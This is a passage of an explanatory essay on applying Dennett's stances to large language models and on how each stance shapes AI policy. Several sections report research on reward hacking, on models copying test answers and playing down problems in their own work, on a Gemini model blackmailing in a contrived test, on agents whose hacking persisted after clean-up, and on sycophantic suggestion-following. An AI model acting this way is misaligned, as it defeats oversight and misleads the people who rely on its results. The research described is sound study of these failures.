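# The intentional stance and the design stance in explaining large language models, and who benefits when one becomes policy

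## What are Dennett's three stances?

The intentional stance and the design stance are two strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett named them, together with the physical stance, and developed them using chess programs, thermostats and mice as examples. In 2026 they appeared in arguments about AI policy. When a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, does harm, an investigator can ask what the model was trying to do (the intentional stance) or what its makers built it to do (the design stance), and the two questions lead to different rules. In *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) asked who benefits when lawmakers write only one of these stances into policy.

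### The physical stance and the design stance

Dennett described all three stances in *Intentional Systems* (1971) and again, with more everyday examples, in *True Believers* (1981), which is also a chapter of his book *The Intentional Stance* (1987).

Someone who takes the physical stance towards a thing predicts its behavior by finding out what it is made of and what is acting on it, then applying the laws of nature. A cook does this on a small scale when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner too long. The method works on everything in principle, but it is hopeless in practice for anything with many interacting parts, because the predictor would have to track too many variables at once.

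Someone who takes the design stance ignores the physics and assumes that a thing has a certain design and will behave as that design requires. Almost anybody can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at the outside, without knowing whether a spring, a battery or sunlight drives it. A more exact prediction requires a more detailed description, perhaps down to the gears, but not what the gears are made of. People also rely on function to predict things that aren't artefacts, as when a gardener prunes a shrub hard and expects denser foliage, or when anyone expects a kidney to filter blood.

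In his 1971 definition, Dennett counted a computer's program as the impermanent part of its design, so a person who works out the machine's response by stepping through the instructions on paper is taking the design stance. He also tied design to function. A wiring diagram counts as a design because each symbol stands for a component with a task, but even a detailed picture of the components doesn't count if it leaves out what they do.

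### The intentional stance

Taking the intentional stance means setting aside a thing's inner workings and treating it as a rational agent. In Dennett's procedure, the predictor then works out which beliefs and desires the thing ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. The predictor expects it to do whatever would best serve those desires if those beliefs were true. This reasoning often, but not always, leads to a single act.

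In the intentional stance, the predictor assigns a system the beliefs and desires it ought to have, without looking inside it to find them. As a working rule, the predictor credits the system with every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. For desires, the predictor begins with basic ones, such as survival and food, and adds whatever the system would consider a means to them. The predictor can also assign false beliefs and self-destructive desires, but each needs a special explanation of how it arose. The predictor starts by assuming perfect rationality and lowers that estimate as mistakes appear.

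In a simple example, a mouse can see a cat waiting at the hole on the left and cheese at the hole on the right. Anyone can predict that the mouse will go right by assuming that it has noticed both, wants the cheese and wants to avoid the cat, even without having studied mice in mazes.

Speech makes beliefs and desires easier to attribute, and also makes the attributions less trustworthy. A diner can order a two-egg mushroom omelette and a half bottle of chilled white Burgundy, a desire too specific for an observer to attribute to a creature that kept silent. But people have to be precise to put a desire into words, and their state of mind may not have been that precise until they spoke. Dennett thought this tempts us to imagine beliefs as sentences stored in the head, which he considered a poor model of belief in general. His caution is relevant to large language models, whose input and output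 are almost entirely sentences.

Dennett himself raised the obvious objection that the intentional stance seems to work on anything. If we suppose that a lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we will correctly predict that it will not move. Dennett replied that this gains us nothing, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. The stance is useful only where it yields predictions that we could not otherwise have made, or could not have made with a practical amount of effort.

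### One chess computer, three predictions

Dennett introduced the stances by asking how a human player might predict the next move of a chess-playing computer.

From the physical stance, the player would trace the electrical energy from the keyboard through every component until the machine printed its reply. Dennett called this a pointless and herculean labour, but said it would work in principle.

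From the design stance, the player would predict the machine's move by obtaining its program and following the instructions for the position on the board. The prediction will be right provided that nothing in the machine breaks down. The player can divide the machine into larger or smaller working parts, such as strategy-generators and consequence-testers, multipliers and dividers, or, at the lowest level, transistors and switches.

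A player who takes the intentional stance ignores the program and asks what the most rational move would be, given the machine's goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence), the rules of chess and the information the machine has. A good prediction also takes into account information beyond the position, such as any record the machine has of its opponent's weakness for exchanging knights for bishops. This method rarely identifies a single move, but it greatly reduces the number of likely ones. Dennett estimated that a typical position has very many legal moves but perhaps half a dozen worth considering.

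In 1971 Dennett already thought the best chess programs had grown too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent who hoped to win had to treat the machine rather like an intelligent human player. Neural networks were therefore not the first systems to be opaque to their own makers. Dennett still saw a use for the other stances. The same person can, without contradiction, take the intentional stance as the machine's opponent, the design stance as its redesigner and the physical stance as its repairman. The choice depends on the job, and an accident investigator's job is more like the redesigner's and the repairman's than the opponent's.

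### What the shortcuts cost

Predicting what a thing will do takes less work from the design stance than from the physical stance, but the predictor has to assume that the thing is in working order. The intentional stance saves more work, but the predictor must also assume that the design is good, so that the thing will do what is rational for it to do. If an assumption is wrong, the prediction may fail, and the predictor has to return to a stance that doesn't depend on that assumption.

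When a system malfunctions, the predictor has to fall back from the intentional or design stance to the physical stance. The predictor cannot work out from an alarm clock's purpose what it will do when filled with liquid helium, or from chess strategy that a computer has flood water in it. Dennett allowed one exception for products designed to fail after a certain time, because their breakdown is part of their function.

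Irrationality has a milder effect. When a prediction about a person goes wrong, we first adjust the beliefs we attributed to her (perhaps she had not heard, perhaps she does not know English) and only later doubt that she is rational. If we have to make too many adjustments, the method becomes cumbersome. We eventually drop the assumption of rationality and predict from what we have learnt about how this particular system responds, which amounts to a kind of design stance.

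In a footnote to *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) wrote that physical-stance predictions trump design-stance predictions, which trump intentional-stance predictions. But the more reliable stances carry over less easily to other cases and usually take too much computation to be practical. The design and intentional stances are also better at coarse predictions than at fine ones. For example, the intentional stance may well predict that a politician will side with the unions against the party, but not the exact words of the politician's speech.

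The intentional stance has a further drawback, which concerns explanation more than prediction. Saying that a system read a message or decided on a move assumes the intelligence that a theory of the system ought to explain. Dennett called this taking out a loan of intelligence, which the theorist must repay by finding mechanisms that do the reading and deciding without a smaller reader or decider inside. He held that theory builders should move from intentional explanations to design-stance ones whenever they can. He added that a successful intentional prediction cannot confirm any particular account of a system's design, because it doesn't rely on one. An investigator may correctly predict what a machine will do by supposing that it wants to win, but this doesn't show how the machine came to behave that way or which of its parts is responsible.

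### Real patterns

Dennett argued in 1981 that beliefs and desires do not depend only on the person using the intentional stance, even if the stance is a convenience. He imagined Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and foresee each motion of the broker's fingers on the telephone. But if they do not see that countless other motions would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market, they have missed something real.

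Ten years later Dennett said more exactly what "really there" means. He used one program to print six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The program made black bars by alternating ten black dots with ten white ones across each row, with a different amount of random interference in each picture. Sending a picture at one bit per dot takes 900 bits. A nearly clean picture can be described much more briefly by giving the repeating pattern and listing the exceptions. As the interference grows, so does the list of exceptions, until the description is no shorter than the full list of dots, which he called the bit map. Dennett counts a pattern in data as real if there is a description of the data more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

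Ordinary image files show the same effect. The website Geometry Matters reproduces a test by Tyler Millhouse with six checkerboard images, each 65 kilobytes before compression and each noisier than the one before. After compression, they take up 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 kilobytes, so the last image has no regularity left for the software to exploit. On this account, pattern is a matter of degree and does not depend on anyone noticing it. Manolo Martínez and a co-author have since derived a more formal criterion from conditional Kolmogorov complexity, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that produces one set of data from another.

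Dennett illustrated the stances with the Game of Life, a grid of cells devised by the mathematician John Conway. Each cell is on or off and has eight neighbours. If exactly two neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is; if exactly three are on, it will be on at the next tick; otherwise it will be off. These rules are the whole physics of the grid, and anyone who applies them can predict its future without error. Certain groups of cells behave like lasting objects, and players have named them. A glider moves diagonally across the grid, changing shape as it goes, and an eater can consume a glider and then repair itself. Someone who uses gliders and eaters to predict what will happen is taking the design stance, and their predictions assume that no stray debris gets in the way.

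In principle, one could build a general-purpose computer from such parts, on a grid of about ten trillion cells, and have it play chess against itself. An observer who knew only the physics would have to calculate the state of trillions of cells through a few hundred thousand ticks to find out what came next. Someone who recognised the chess game could instead predict it by working out White's best move in his head. He might be wrong, since the program may play badly or debris may break the machine, but he avoids an enormous amount of calculation, which is possible only because the pattern is there.

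The same argument allows for more than one pattern. Dennett imagined two gamblers betting on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple rule and expects many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to calculate much more. Both can get rich, and neither is deluded. Similarly, two people could interpret the same woman's conduct in terms of different beliefs and desires. Both interpretations could be reliable over the long run and still disagree on a crucial case, and Dennett thought there might be no deeper fact to decide between them. If he was right, it may be impossible to establish what a machine intended on a particular occasion.

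### Consciousness

None of this involves a claim about inner experience. Dennett wrote that we treat chess computers as intentional systems whatever we think about their consciousness or their moral standing, and that the decision to do so is "pragmatic, and is not intrinsically right or wrong". A player who dislikes the word "belief" can say "information-store" and will arrive at the same predictions. It is much easier, he observed, to decide whether a machine can be an intentional system than whether it can be conscious or morally responsible. (Whether successful prediction is enough for belief is another matter. He came to argue that it is, and many philosophers disagree.)

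The intentional stance may be optional in principle but hard to avoid in practice. In a 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*, quoted in Crooked Timber's *Counterfeit digital persons* (2023), Dennett warned that our inclination to take it towards anything that seems to talk sensibly is "almost impossible to resist, even for experts".

### How a language model is made and run

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The developer starts with random weights and an enormous store of text. Training software feeds in a passage, the model gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software adjusts the weights slightly so that the model would give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Over trillions of tokens, the predictions become very good. Programmers write the training software, but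 they do not write the weights, and they could not learn what each weight is for from a print-out of them. Under the 1971 definition, such a print-out is not a design, just as a wiring diagram that leaves out the functions of the parts is not a design.

To produce text, other software runs the model on the words so far, picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Toohey (2026), in *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word*, relays an example from Chiang, a science fiction author, to show that a chat works the same way. If a model is given a line announcing a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan, it will generate the dialogue. If the speakers are instead a helpful AI chatbot and a user, and a person types the user's part, the process is the same. Chiang concludes that the chatbot is as fictional as the Caesar, though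 one can accept this description of how the text is produced without accepting his conclusion.

A model trained only to predict text is an erratic assistant. It may well follow a question with more questions, as an exam paper would. Developers therefore add post-training, in which they show the model examples of good replies and use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, people or programs score the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a programming task, the score can come from an automatic test of the code. Habits learnt this way can carry over to other settings. *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* (Fernández-Macías, 2026) describes OpenAI agents whose hacking and coordination were reinforced during training and reappeared in a later test, despite a clean-up of the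 systems in between.

A company that builds a product on a model usually puts standing instructions, called the system prompt, before anything the user types. This prompt gives the model more text to continue from without changing its weights, and post-training has made the model likely to follow it.

On its own, a model only produces text. Software around it can treat text in an agreed format as a command to search the web or run a program, carry out the command, and give the model the result. These connections are called tools. An AI agent is a model with tools, running in a loop so it can take many steps towards a task. The software also controls which files and networks the agent can access and whether a person has to approve a step before it happens.

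Several parties therefore help determine what an agent is for. The developer chooses the training text and decides what post-training will reward. The business that deploys the agent writes the system prompt and connects the tools, and the user sets the task. Each may give a different answer when asked what the agent was built to do.

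## What does the design stance explain about a language model?

A language model has several designs, made at different times and often by different companies, whereas anyone can read an alarm clock's design off its dial. To explain the model's behaviour from the design stance, we must first decide what counts as its design.

The design stance explains a language model's behavior by its training objective, its training text and the rewards used in post-training. The business that deploys the model then adds a system prompt, tools and permission to do certain things without a person's approval. The test environment is also part of the explanation, because a developer can fix only the faults that its tests reveal.

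Developers choose and edit the training text. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder describes how, starting in about 2023, they moved from training on whatever the web contained to designing a curriculum, with general text first and good conversation or code afterwards. Removing repeated passages, cookie notices and placeholder text reduced one crawl of the web from 6.1 terabytes to 750 gigabytes.

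### Why a chatbot invents a citation

Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for court decisions that support an argument, and two of the five it returns do not exist. Each layer of the chatbot's design can help explain this result.

| Layer | What it could explain about the false citations |
|---|---|
| Training objective | Citations have a regular form, and text of that form is probable whether or not the case exists. |
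| Training data | Famous decisions appear very often and obscure ones hardly at all, so errors are likelier on obscure points. |
| Post-training rewards | Graders who do not look cases up may prefer a full, confident list to an admission of ignorance. |
| System prompt | An instruction to support every statement with a case discourages an answer without one. |
| Tools | Without a legal database to search, the model has only its weights to draw on. |
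| Permissions | If the software can file a document without a person's approval, the false citation reaches the court. |
| Test environment | If the developer tested only questions that have good answers, the fault never appeared. |

The permissions explain how the false citation reached a judge, but not why the model wrote it. Someone taking the intentional stance might say that the model wanted to please the lawyer, and could well predict the next false citation that way, but still wouldn't know whether to change the rewards, connect a database or require a human check. Different companies may be responsible for each of those changes.

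### Function and decisions

In Dennett's design stance, we predict what a thing will do from its function. In the policy debate, the term means something closer to history, an account of the decisions by designers and managers that led to the behaviour. Salvaggio uses it this way to find out where a model's apparent "trying" came from and what its designers wanted from it. He gives the example of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and warned that competition was leading AI companies to abandon safety protocols. Salvaggio objects that Coxon still described the model as an independent actor and did not ask how the competition had shaped it. Explaining that influence would probably require discussing deadlines and budgets, which play no part in Dennett's procedure.

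The two approaches give the same result for an alarm clock, because the clock performs the function its maker chose. They can give different results for a trained model. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a well-known program that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, a function nobody had chosen. If the coin is moved, anyone who predicts from the function the designers chose will wrongly expect the program to go to the coin, while anyone who has worked out what the program learned will predict correctly. Someone investigating the decisions behind the program would report that somebody had put the coin in the same place every time, which is the fact that would interest a court hearing a product liability claim.

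Salvaggio also cites the British cyberneticist Stafford Beer's maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. By that standard, the program's purpose is to run right, whatever its designers intended. The maxim is therefore better suited to predicting behavior from function than to finding out what the designers wanted.

*Making the “stance” explicit*, a short essay on Dennett's stances, discusses a similar mistake about rewards. The AI researcher Alex Turner objected that his colleagues often spoke as if a model trained for reward must have reward as its goal. Training selected the model for high reward, which is a fact about its design, but the design alone doesn't show whether the model has that goal, or any goal. The program that runs right, for example, earned plenty of reward without needing to represent it.

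### "Grown, not built"

AI companies and some of their fiercest critics share an argument that appears to rule out the design stance. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that generative AI systems are grown more than they are built. He compared developers to people who set the conditions in which a plant grows but do not decide its exact structure. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made much the same point in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Amodei gave it as a reason to study the insides of models, and Yudkowsky and Soares gave it as a reason to stop building them. Salvaggio thinks the argument serves the industry as an excuse, though none of the three offered it as one.

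The argument starts from the fact that nobody writes a model's weights. The second premise is that nobody can read the weights well enough to tell what the model will do, which is largely true, although researchers can trace some of the mechanisms. The next step, which Salvaggio attributes to his opponents, is that nobody can predict the system's behavior from its developers' decisions any longer. This leads easily to the conclusion that the model's own beliefs and aims are the only explanation left.

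Unreadable weights don't necessarily make a model's behaviour unpredictable. No one designed a kidney, but Dennett still applied the design stance to organisms, because natural selection gives their parts functions. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. Clark's nutcrackers hide thousands of seeds every year and have to find them again months later, while their relatives the scrub jays rely much less on stored food. Even without a map of a nutcracker's brain, one would expect nutcrackers to have the better spatial memory, and in tests they did.

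Experiments on how well developers can steer the models they train have had mixed results so far. OpenAI added a small amount of data to a realistic reinforcement learning run, meant to bring out chosen traits, such as concern for human welfare, in difficult situations. The resulting model was measurably more truthful and more open to correction. It also improved on dozens of other evaluations, including some for deception and for reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not want.

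Removing a trait can be harder than adding one. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) report from work at Google DeepMind that deleting post-training examples of an unwanted behaviour is often a surprisingly poor way to remove it. The team traced two behaviours of a Gemini model, confusion about the date and blackmail in a highly contrived test, largely to the "teacher", the model that had written the example replies. For some small sets of prompts, the behaviours disappeared when a different teacher wrote the replies, but not when the team dropped the prompts. The team still could not tell which examples passed on the behaviours. A careful reader of the training data would therefore probably not have foreseen the blackmail, but it did depend on the developer's choice of teacher, which the developer could change.

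Salvaggio replies to the slogan "grown, not built" that designers do not control every output, but they do set the range of possible outputs and the conditions under which the model can act. The point about conditions is stronger, because programmers write an AI agent's tools and permissions in ordinary code, so the slogan is false of that part of the agent. The point about range is weaker, because training makes some outputs far more likely than others but still leaves the model able to produce almost any string of text.

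### Embers of Autoregression

McCoy and colleagues give a worked example of predicting a language model's behavior from its training objective alone. They treated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as systems that had developed to predict each word of Internet text from the words before it, a task called autoregression. They asked what habits such a system would have, then looked for those habits in tasks that seem unrelated to prediction. They call this approach teleological, from the Greek word for a goal, and it is very close to Dennett's design stance.

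The central prediction comes from a short piece of probability theory. Suppose that a model has to decode a message. Its training favours the output that is most probable given the input, P(output | input). By Bayes' rule, this is the output with the highest value of

P(input | output) × P(output).

The left-hand factor measures how well a candidate fits the message, and the right-hand factor how likely the candidate is as a piece of text in its own right. In a simple cipher only one answer fits, so its likelihood as text should make no difference. But a neural network estimates the fit imperfectly. Several candidates stay in play, and the likelier text then has an advantage. (McCoy and colleagues do not suppose that a model carries out this calculation, only that it will behave somewhat like a system that does.)

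They therefore expected models to be correct more often when the right answer was a likely piece of text. They also expected models to do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty, since the training text contains more examples of the common ones. They expected the likelihood of the input to matter less.

To test this, they used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The same method undoes all 25 possible shifts, but people use some much more than others. Online forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, Julius Caesar used 3, and 1 is the obvious choice for a textbook. The researchers encoded 100 sentences from a news site with every shift and asked the models to decode them, each time naming the shift and giving an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, and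 at least half with a shift of 13. It decoded fewer than 3% with any other shift, including 2% with a shift of 2. A person who can undo shifts of 1 and 3 can also undo a shift of 2, so anyone who assumed GPT-4 knew how shift ciphers work would have predicted its results badly.

The researchers then kept the shift at 13 and changed the sentences. GPT-4's accuracy was 51% when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was an improbable jumble of words. Many of its wrong answers, here and with the rarer shifts, were fluent English. One message, encoded with a shift of 12, was a remark that something had not been planned from the beginning. GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

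Alphabetical order appears about 150 times as often in web text as reverse alphabetical order. GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order, but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order. For numbers, ascending and descending order are about equally common, and GPT-4 sorted 82% and 80% of lists correctly, so the reversal itself was not what made the word task harder.

GPT-4's results did not all fit this explanation. It did worse with a shift of 13 than with 1 or 3, even though 13 is by far the most common shift on the web. This may be because its training text differed from the sample the researchers used to count how often each shift appears. They also left post-training out of their analysis, reasoning that the next-word phase was much longer and probably mattered more.

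A year later the same group tested OpenAI's o1, for which that assumption was more doubtful because it had been trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in steps before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1 had overcome much of the trouble with rare tasks. GPT-4 had formed acronyms from the first letters of words 76% of the time and from the second letters 3% of the time, while o1 succeeded 100% and 99.9% of the time. But o1 still favored likely text. On ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable, and it generally used more reasoning tokens on the improbable ones. When the researchers made the sorting task harder by choosing words that all began with the letter *i*, the gap between the two sorting directions returned.

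These figures describe models from 2023 and 2024, and current models solve far harder problems than word lists and Caesar ciphers. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some tasks would be harder than others for a system with this history, not that a language model could not do them. The results for o1 fit that claim. They also fit the wider approach, since the developer added a new kind of training and the model's behaviour changed as one would expect.

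### Which traits does training favour?

The effects of reinforcement learning are harder to predict in the same way, because the rewards may favour behaviour that no one thought to mention when setting them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework meant to measure the pressures in training that make a trait more or less common. Most discussion has been qualitative, and the authors want numbers that researchers can compare and test. They also hope that developers who know which pressure produces a bad trait will be able to remove the cause.

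Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), a group at Cambridge, had published a similar framework the month before in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. They begin with the long-tailed widowbird, an African bird whose males have tail feathers about half a metre long. Females prefer long tails, so long tails spread, although a longer tail does not itself make a bird fitter. The paper argues that a trait can spread through a model's outputs in the same way, and calls this hitchhiking. If the trait tends to occur in answers that earn high rewards, training will make it more common, even if nobody rewards the trait itself.

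Their formula turned out to be the Price equation, with which biologists track the average level of a trait in a population over successive generations. Let *s* be the amount of the trait in an answer, and let *ω* be the factor by which one training step changes that answer's probability. The change in the average level of the trait is then

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs].

The first term is the covariance between the two quantities. It is positive if the answers that become more probable tend to have more of the trait. The second term accounts for any change in the trait score of a given answer, which can happen when researchers measure a trait inside the model. This term is zero for traits they can read in the text, since a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

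Suppose 40% of a model's answers flatter the user, and one training step makes each of those answers 1.3 times as probable and each of the others 0.8 times as probable. The share of flattering answers rises to 0.4 × 1.3, or 52%. The increase, 0.12, equals the covariance between whether an answer flatters and the factor by which its probability changes. This can happen even if the scoring wasn't designed to reward flattery, as long as flattering answers happened to score better.

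Soubki and colleagues tried this on a small language model answering multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each training prompt also contained a suggestion from another person, such as "Another person suggested D." The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The share of correct suggestions varied across training runs from 10% to 90%. The researchers then gave the models 512 test questions with wrong suggestions, to see whether changing the suggestion changed the answer. Models trained on suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong one. The paper's example question has four options, so a suggestion that is right half the time beats guessing, which may be why following suggestions increased the reward. The Price equation closely tracked the growth of this habit.

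However, the equation partly describes the training step after the fact. To calculate *ω*, the researchers need the model as it is after the step, so the close match shows that the equation adds up more than it shows that anyone could have predicted the outcome. A forecast would have to use something available earlier, such as how strongly the trait and the reward are correlated in the answers the model already gives. The group's simulations support this idea. A trait spread when it was correlated with the quality that earned reward, and declined when the correlation was negative. A trait that no answer displayed could not spread, however useful it might have been.

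One forecast concerns reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and produces that instead of doing the task as intended. *Physics of RL*, an earlier essay built on a simplified mathematical model, hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. Training reinforces a specialized skill only on the kind of task it helps with, but it can reinforce the habit of looking for whatever earns reward on every kind of task. In the simplified model, this habit can start out very rare and still come to dominate if the training is diverse enough. Apollo Research's framework leads to a similar prediction when the amount of compute is fixed.

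It is less clear whether real models behave like this. Højmark and colleagues took versions of a model from different stages of its reinforcement learning and used invented documents to teach them that the grader favored one thing and some other authority favored another. Later versions more often did what the grader favored. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with unusually well-documented training, and did not find it.

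### Behaviour nobody specified

Someone who predicts current models' behavior from a product's stated purpose will often be wrong. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists things these models routinely do to score well without being told to, such as writing code that contains the expected test answers, training on the test set and playing down problems in their own work. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports on models trained in four games with loopholes, including a flawed measure of success and a chance to tamper with the reward. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

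Whether a coding model that copies in the test answers has malfunctioned depends on its function. If its function is to write working programs, it has malfunctioned, and Dennett's predictor has to give up the design stance. If its function is whatever the rewards selected, it is working properly, and anyone who knew about the loophole could have predicted the behaviour. But developers often learn of a loophole only because a model has used it, so an explanation from the design can be correct but come too late to predict the behaviour.

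Some researchers think the vocabulary is at fault. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, proposes describing a model as a collection of computations that influence its actions and that gain or lose influence during training, which would keep the language close to the process that produces the behaviour. *Making the “stance” explicit* goes further and suggests that some behaviour may not fit any of Dennett's three stances, just as the shapes made by a very large flock of birds seem not to.

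### The strict design stance

Salvaggio defends the design stance but criticises the strict version held by its most committed supporters, in which a language model is completely predictable, or its output is meaningless because there is no one to mean it. The experiments on filtering and loopholes refute the claim of complete predictability. Against the claim about meaning, Salvaggio points out that a string of text can open an application or run a program, with the same effects whether or not anything intended them.

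Calling GPT "just a text predictor" is a milder form of the same error. *Making the “stance” explicit* accepts that the original training was for predicting text, but the word "just" wrongly implies that no other way of explaining the model is worth trying. The phrase is also out of date as a description of the design, because chat models are trained further for other purposes.

Salvaggio's last objection to the strict view is that its supporters take any talk of what a model wants as proof that the speaker has been fooled into thinking it has a mind. He often finds it useful to ask what a model is trying to do, though he does not think it has beliefs.

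## Does a language model have beliefs if treating it as a believer works?

Salvaggio asks what a model is trying to do without crediting it with beliefs. Dennett thought this position was hard to hold. In *True Believers* he wrote that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer", and that there is nothing more to being a believer. Philosophers call this view interpretationism. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a paper on whether AI systems could have lives that go well or badly, also attributes it to the philosopher Donald Davidson.

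Applied to language models, interpretationism gives a short argument:

1. A system has a belief if, and only if, an interpretation of it as a rational agent with that belief predicts its behaviour well.
2. Such interpretations predict the behaviour of some language models well.
3. Those models therefore have beliefs.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject interpretationism or deny that the interpretation works.

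The answer depends largely on what counts as predicting well. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) ask for an explanation that is simpler than its rivals and still accurate in a wide range of circumstances, including ones that never arise. Saying that an apple wants to reach the ground explains its fall about as simply as gravity does, but predicts less accurately what the apple would do in other conditions. A full account of a woman's cells might explain why she bought a coffee, but it would be far more complicated than saying that she wanted one, without enough gain in accuracy to justify the complexity. By this test, the woman has beliefs and desires and the apple has none.

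The interpreter should also attribute no more belief than the behaviour supports. Dennett was willing to treat a thermostat as a very simple believer. But a thermostat cannot distinguish rooms or boilers from other things, so at most it believes that some unspecified thing has too much of some unspecified quality.

### Balzac's wedding

In *What are large language models doing?* (2024), the philosopher Keith Frankish describes treating ChatGPT 3.5 as a believer. He asked it where the French novelist Honoré de Balzac was married, and it answered Berdychiv, Ukraine. In reply to further questions, it said that Balzac was not in Rome that day, that his bride was also in Berdychiv, and that a reader named Sally should go there to see where her favourite author, Balzac, had married. Frankish thinks nobody could have predicted these replies without attributing to the model the belief that Balzac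 was married in Berdychiv. From the design stance, one could have predicted only that the replies would suit the questions. Someone chatting with a model in a language they don't know is in the same position, because they can expect sensible replies but can't tell what those will be.

The test is better evidence of consistency within one conversation than of a settled belief. ChatGPT named the town early on, and the software fed the whole conversation back to the model at every turn. The later replies may therefore have depended more on that text than on anything stored in the weights. In another of Frankish's trials, ChatGPT said the wedding was in Paris.

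Defenders of the intentional stance also argue that users have no workable substitute for it. Knowing about a language model's layers and graphics cards doesn't help anyone write a better prompt, whereas asking what the model has misunderstood often does. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, give an everyday example in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. A programmer realises that Gemini is confused because it thinks the project uses one Python tool when the project uses another, and adds a line to the prompt. This is a good reason to use the stance, but unless interpretationism is true, it is not a reason to think the model has beliefs.

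### A machine that looks up its answers

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. At each turn, it looks up the conversation so far in a table and prints the stored reply, so it could talk exactly as an intelligent person would. If predictable behaviour is all there is to belief, the machine has as many beliefs as that person. Block thought it had no intelligence of its own, because the programmers had done all the thinking when they filled in the table.

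One reply is that nobody could build Block's machine. Even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, a table of every hundred-word exchange would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A language model has far too few weights to store such a table, so it has to rely on regularities in its training text. Real models therefore work differently from Block's machine, but interpretationism is a theory of what belief is, so it ought to give the right answer about imaginary machines as well.

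Another reply lets the interpreter look inside the system. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, recalls "radical interpretation", a project in which philosophers of the 1970s asked how one could work out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings from scratch. Davidson gave the interpreter only the stranger's behaviour, while David Lewis allowed every physical fact about the stranger. Lewis's interpreter could open Block's machine, find the table and decline to call the machine a believer. However, an interpretationist who accepts this can no longer infer that a chatbot, or anything else, has beliefs from successful prediction alone.

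Smith and colleagues imagine a similar machine, a huge table that stores a language model's replies, some of which look like deliberate lies. A lie detector that examined the table's contents could not predict the next lie, because the stored lies need not share any feature that distinguishes them from the other entries.

### What would have to be inside a believer

Frankish calls theories like Dennett's shallow because they treat beliefs as dispositions of a whole system, much like character traits. Deep theories treat a belief as an internal state that represents the world and helps cause behaviour. Frankish adopts a shallow theory partly because people attribute beliefs to each other without assuming anything about brains, and partly to give language models the benefit of the doubt.

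Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four conditions for counting a state inside a language model as belief-like. The state should be accurate where the model is competent, be coherent, work the same way across subjects, and affect what the model does. The last condition excludes a signal that matches the truth but plays no part in producing the output.

Language models might meet a stricter standard for belief than being usefully treated as believers. Goldstein and Levinstein compared them with several philosophical theories of representation and concluded that they meet the main conditions. They were less sure about action, because they found the evidence suggestive but not decisive that a model's outputs are stable enough to count as pursuing goals.

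Finding a representation is only part of finding a belief. Chalmers points out that a researcher who sees that a model's concepts of killing and of humans are both active does not know whether the model represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if the researcher knew the whole sentence, they would still need to know the model's attitude to it. A model might represent that lenders often refuse loans to some group because it believes this, has it as a goal, or is supposing it for the sake of argument. Chalmers wants researchers to build systems that log all of a model's most relevant attitudes over time, which he calls thought logging, but he describes this as a long-term project.

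### Where talk of belief belongs

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, accepts that it does no harm to say a phone "thinks" it is in the car park, because everyone knows this is shorthand. But chatbots are so fluent that people may forget that saying a chatbot "thinks" is shorthand too.

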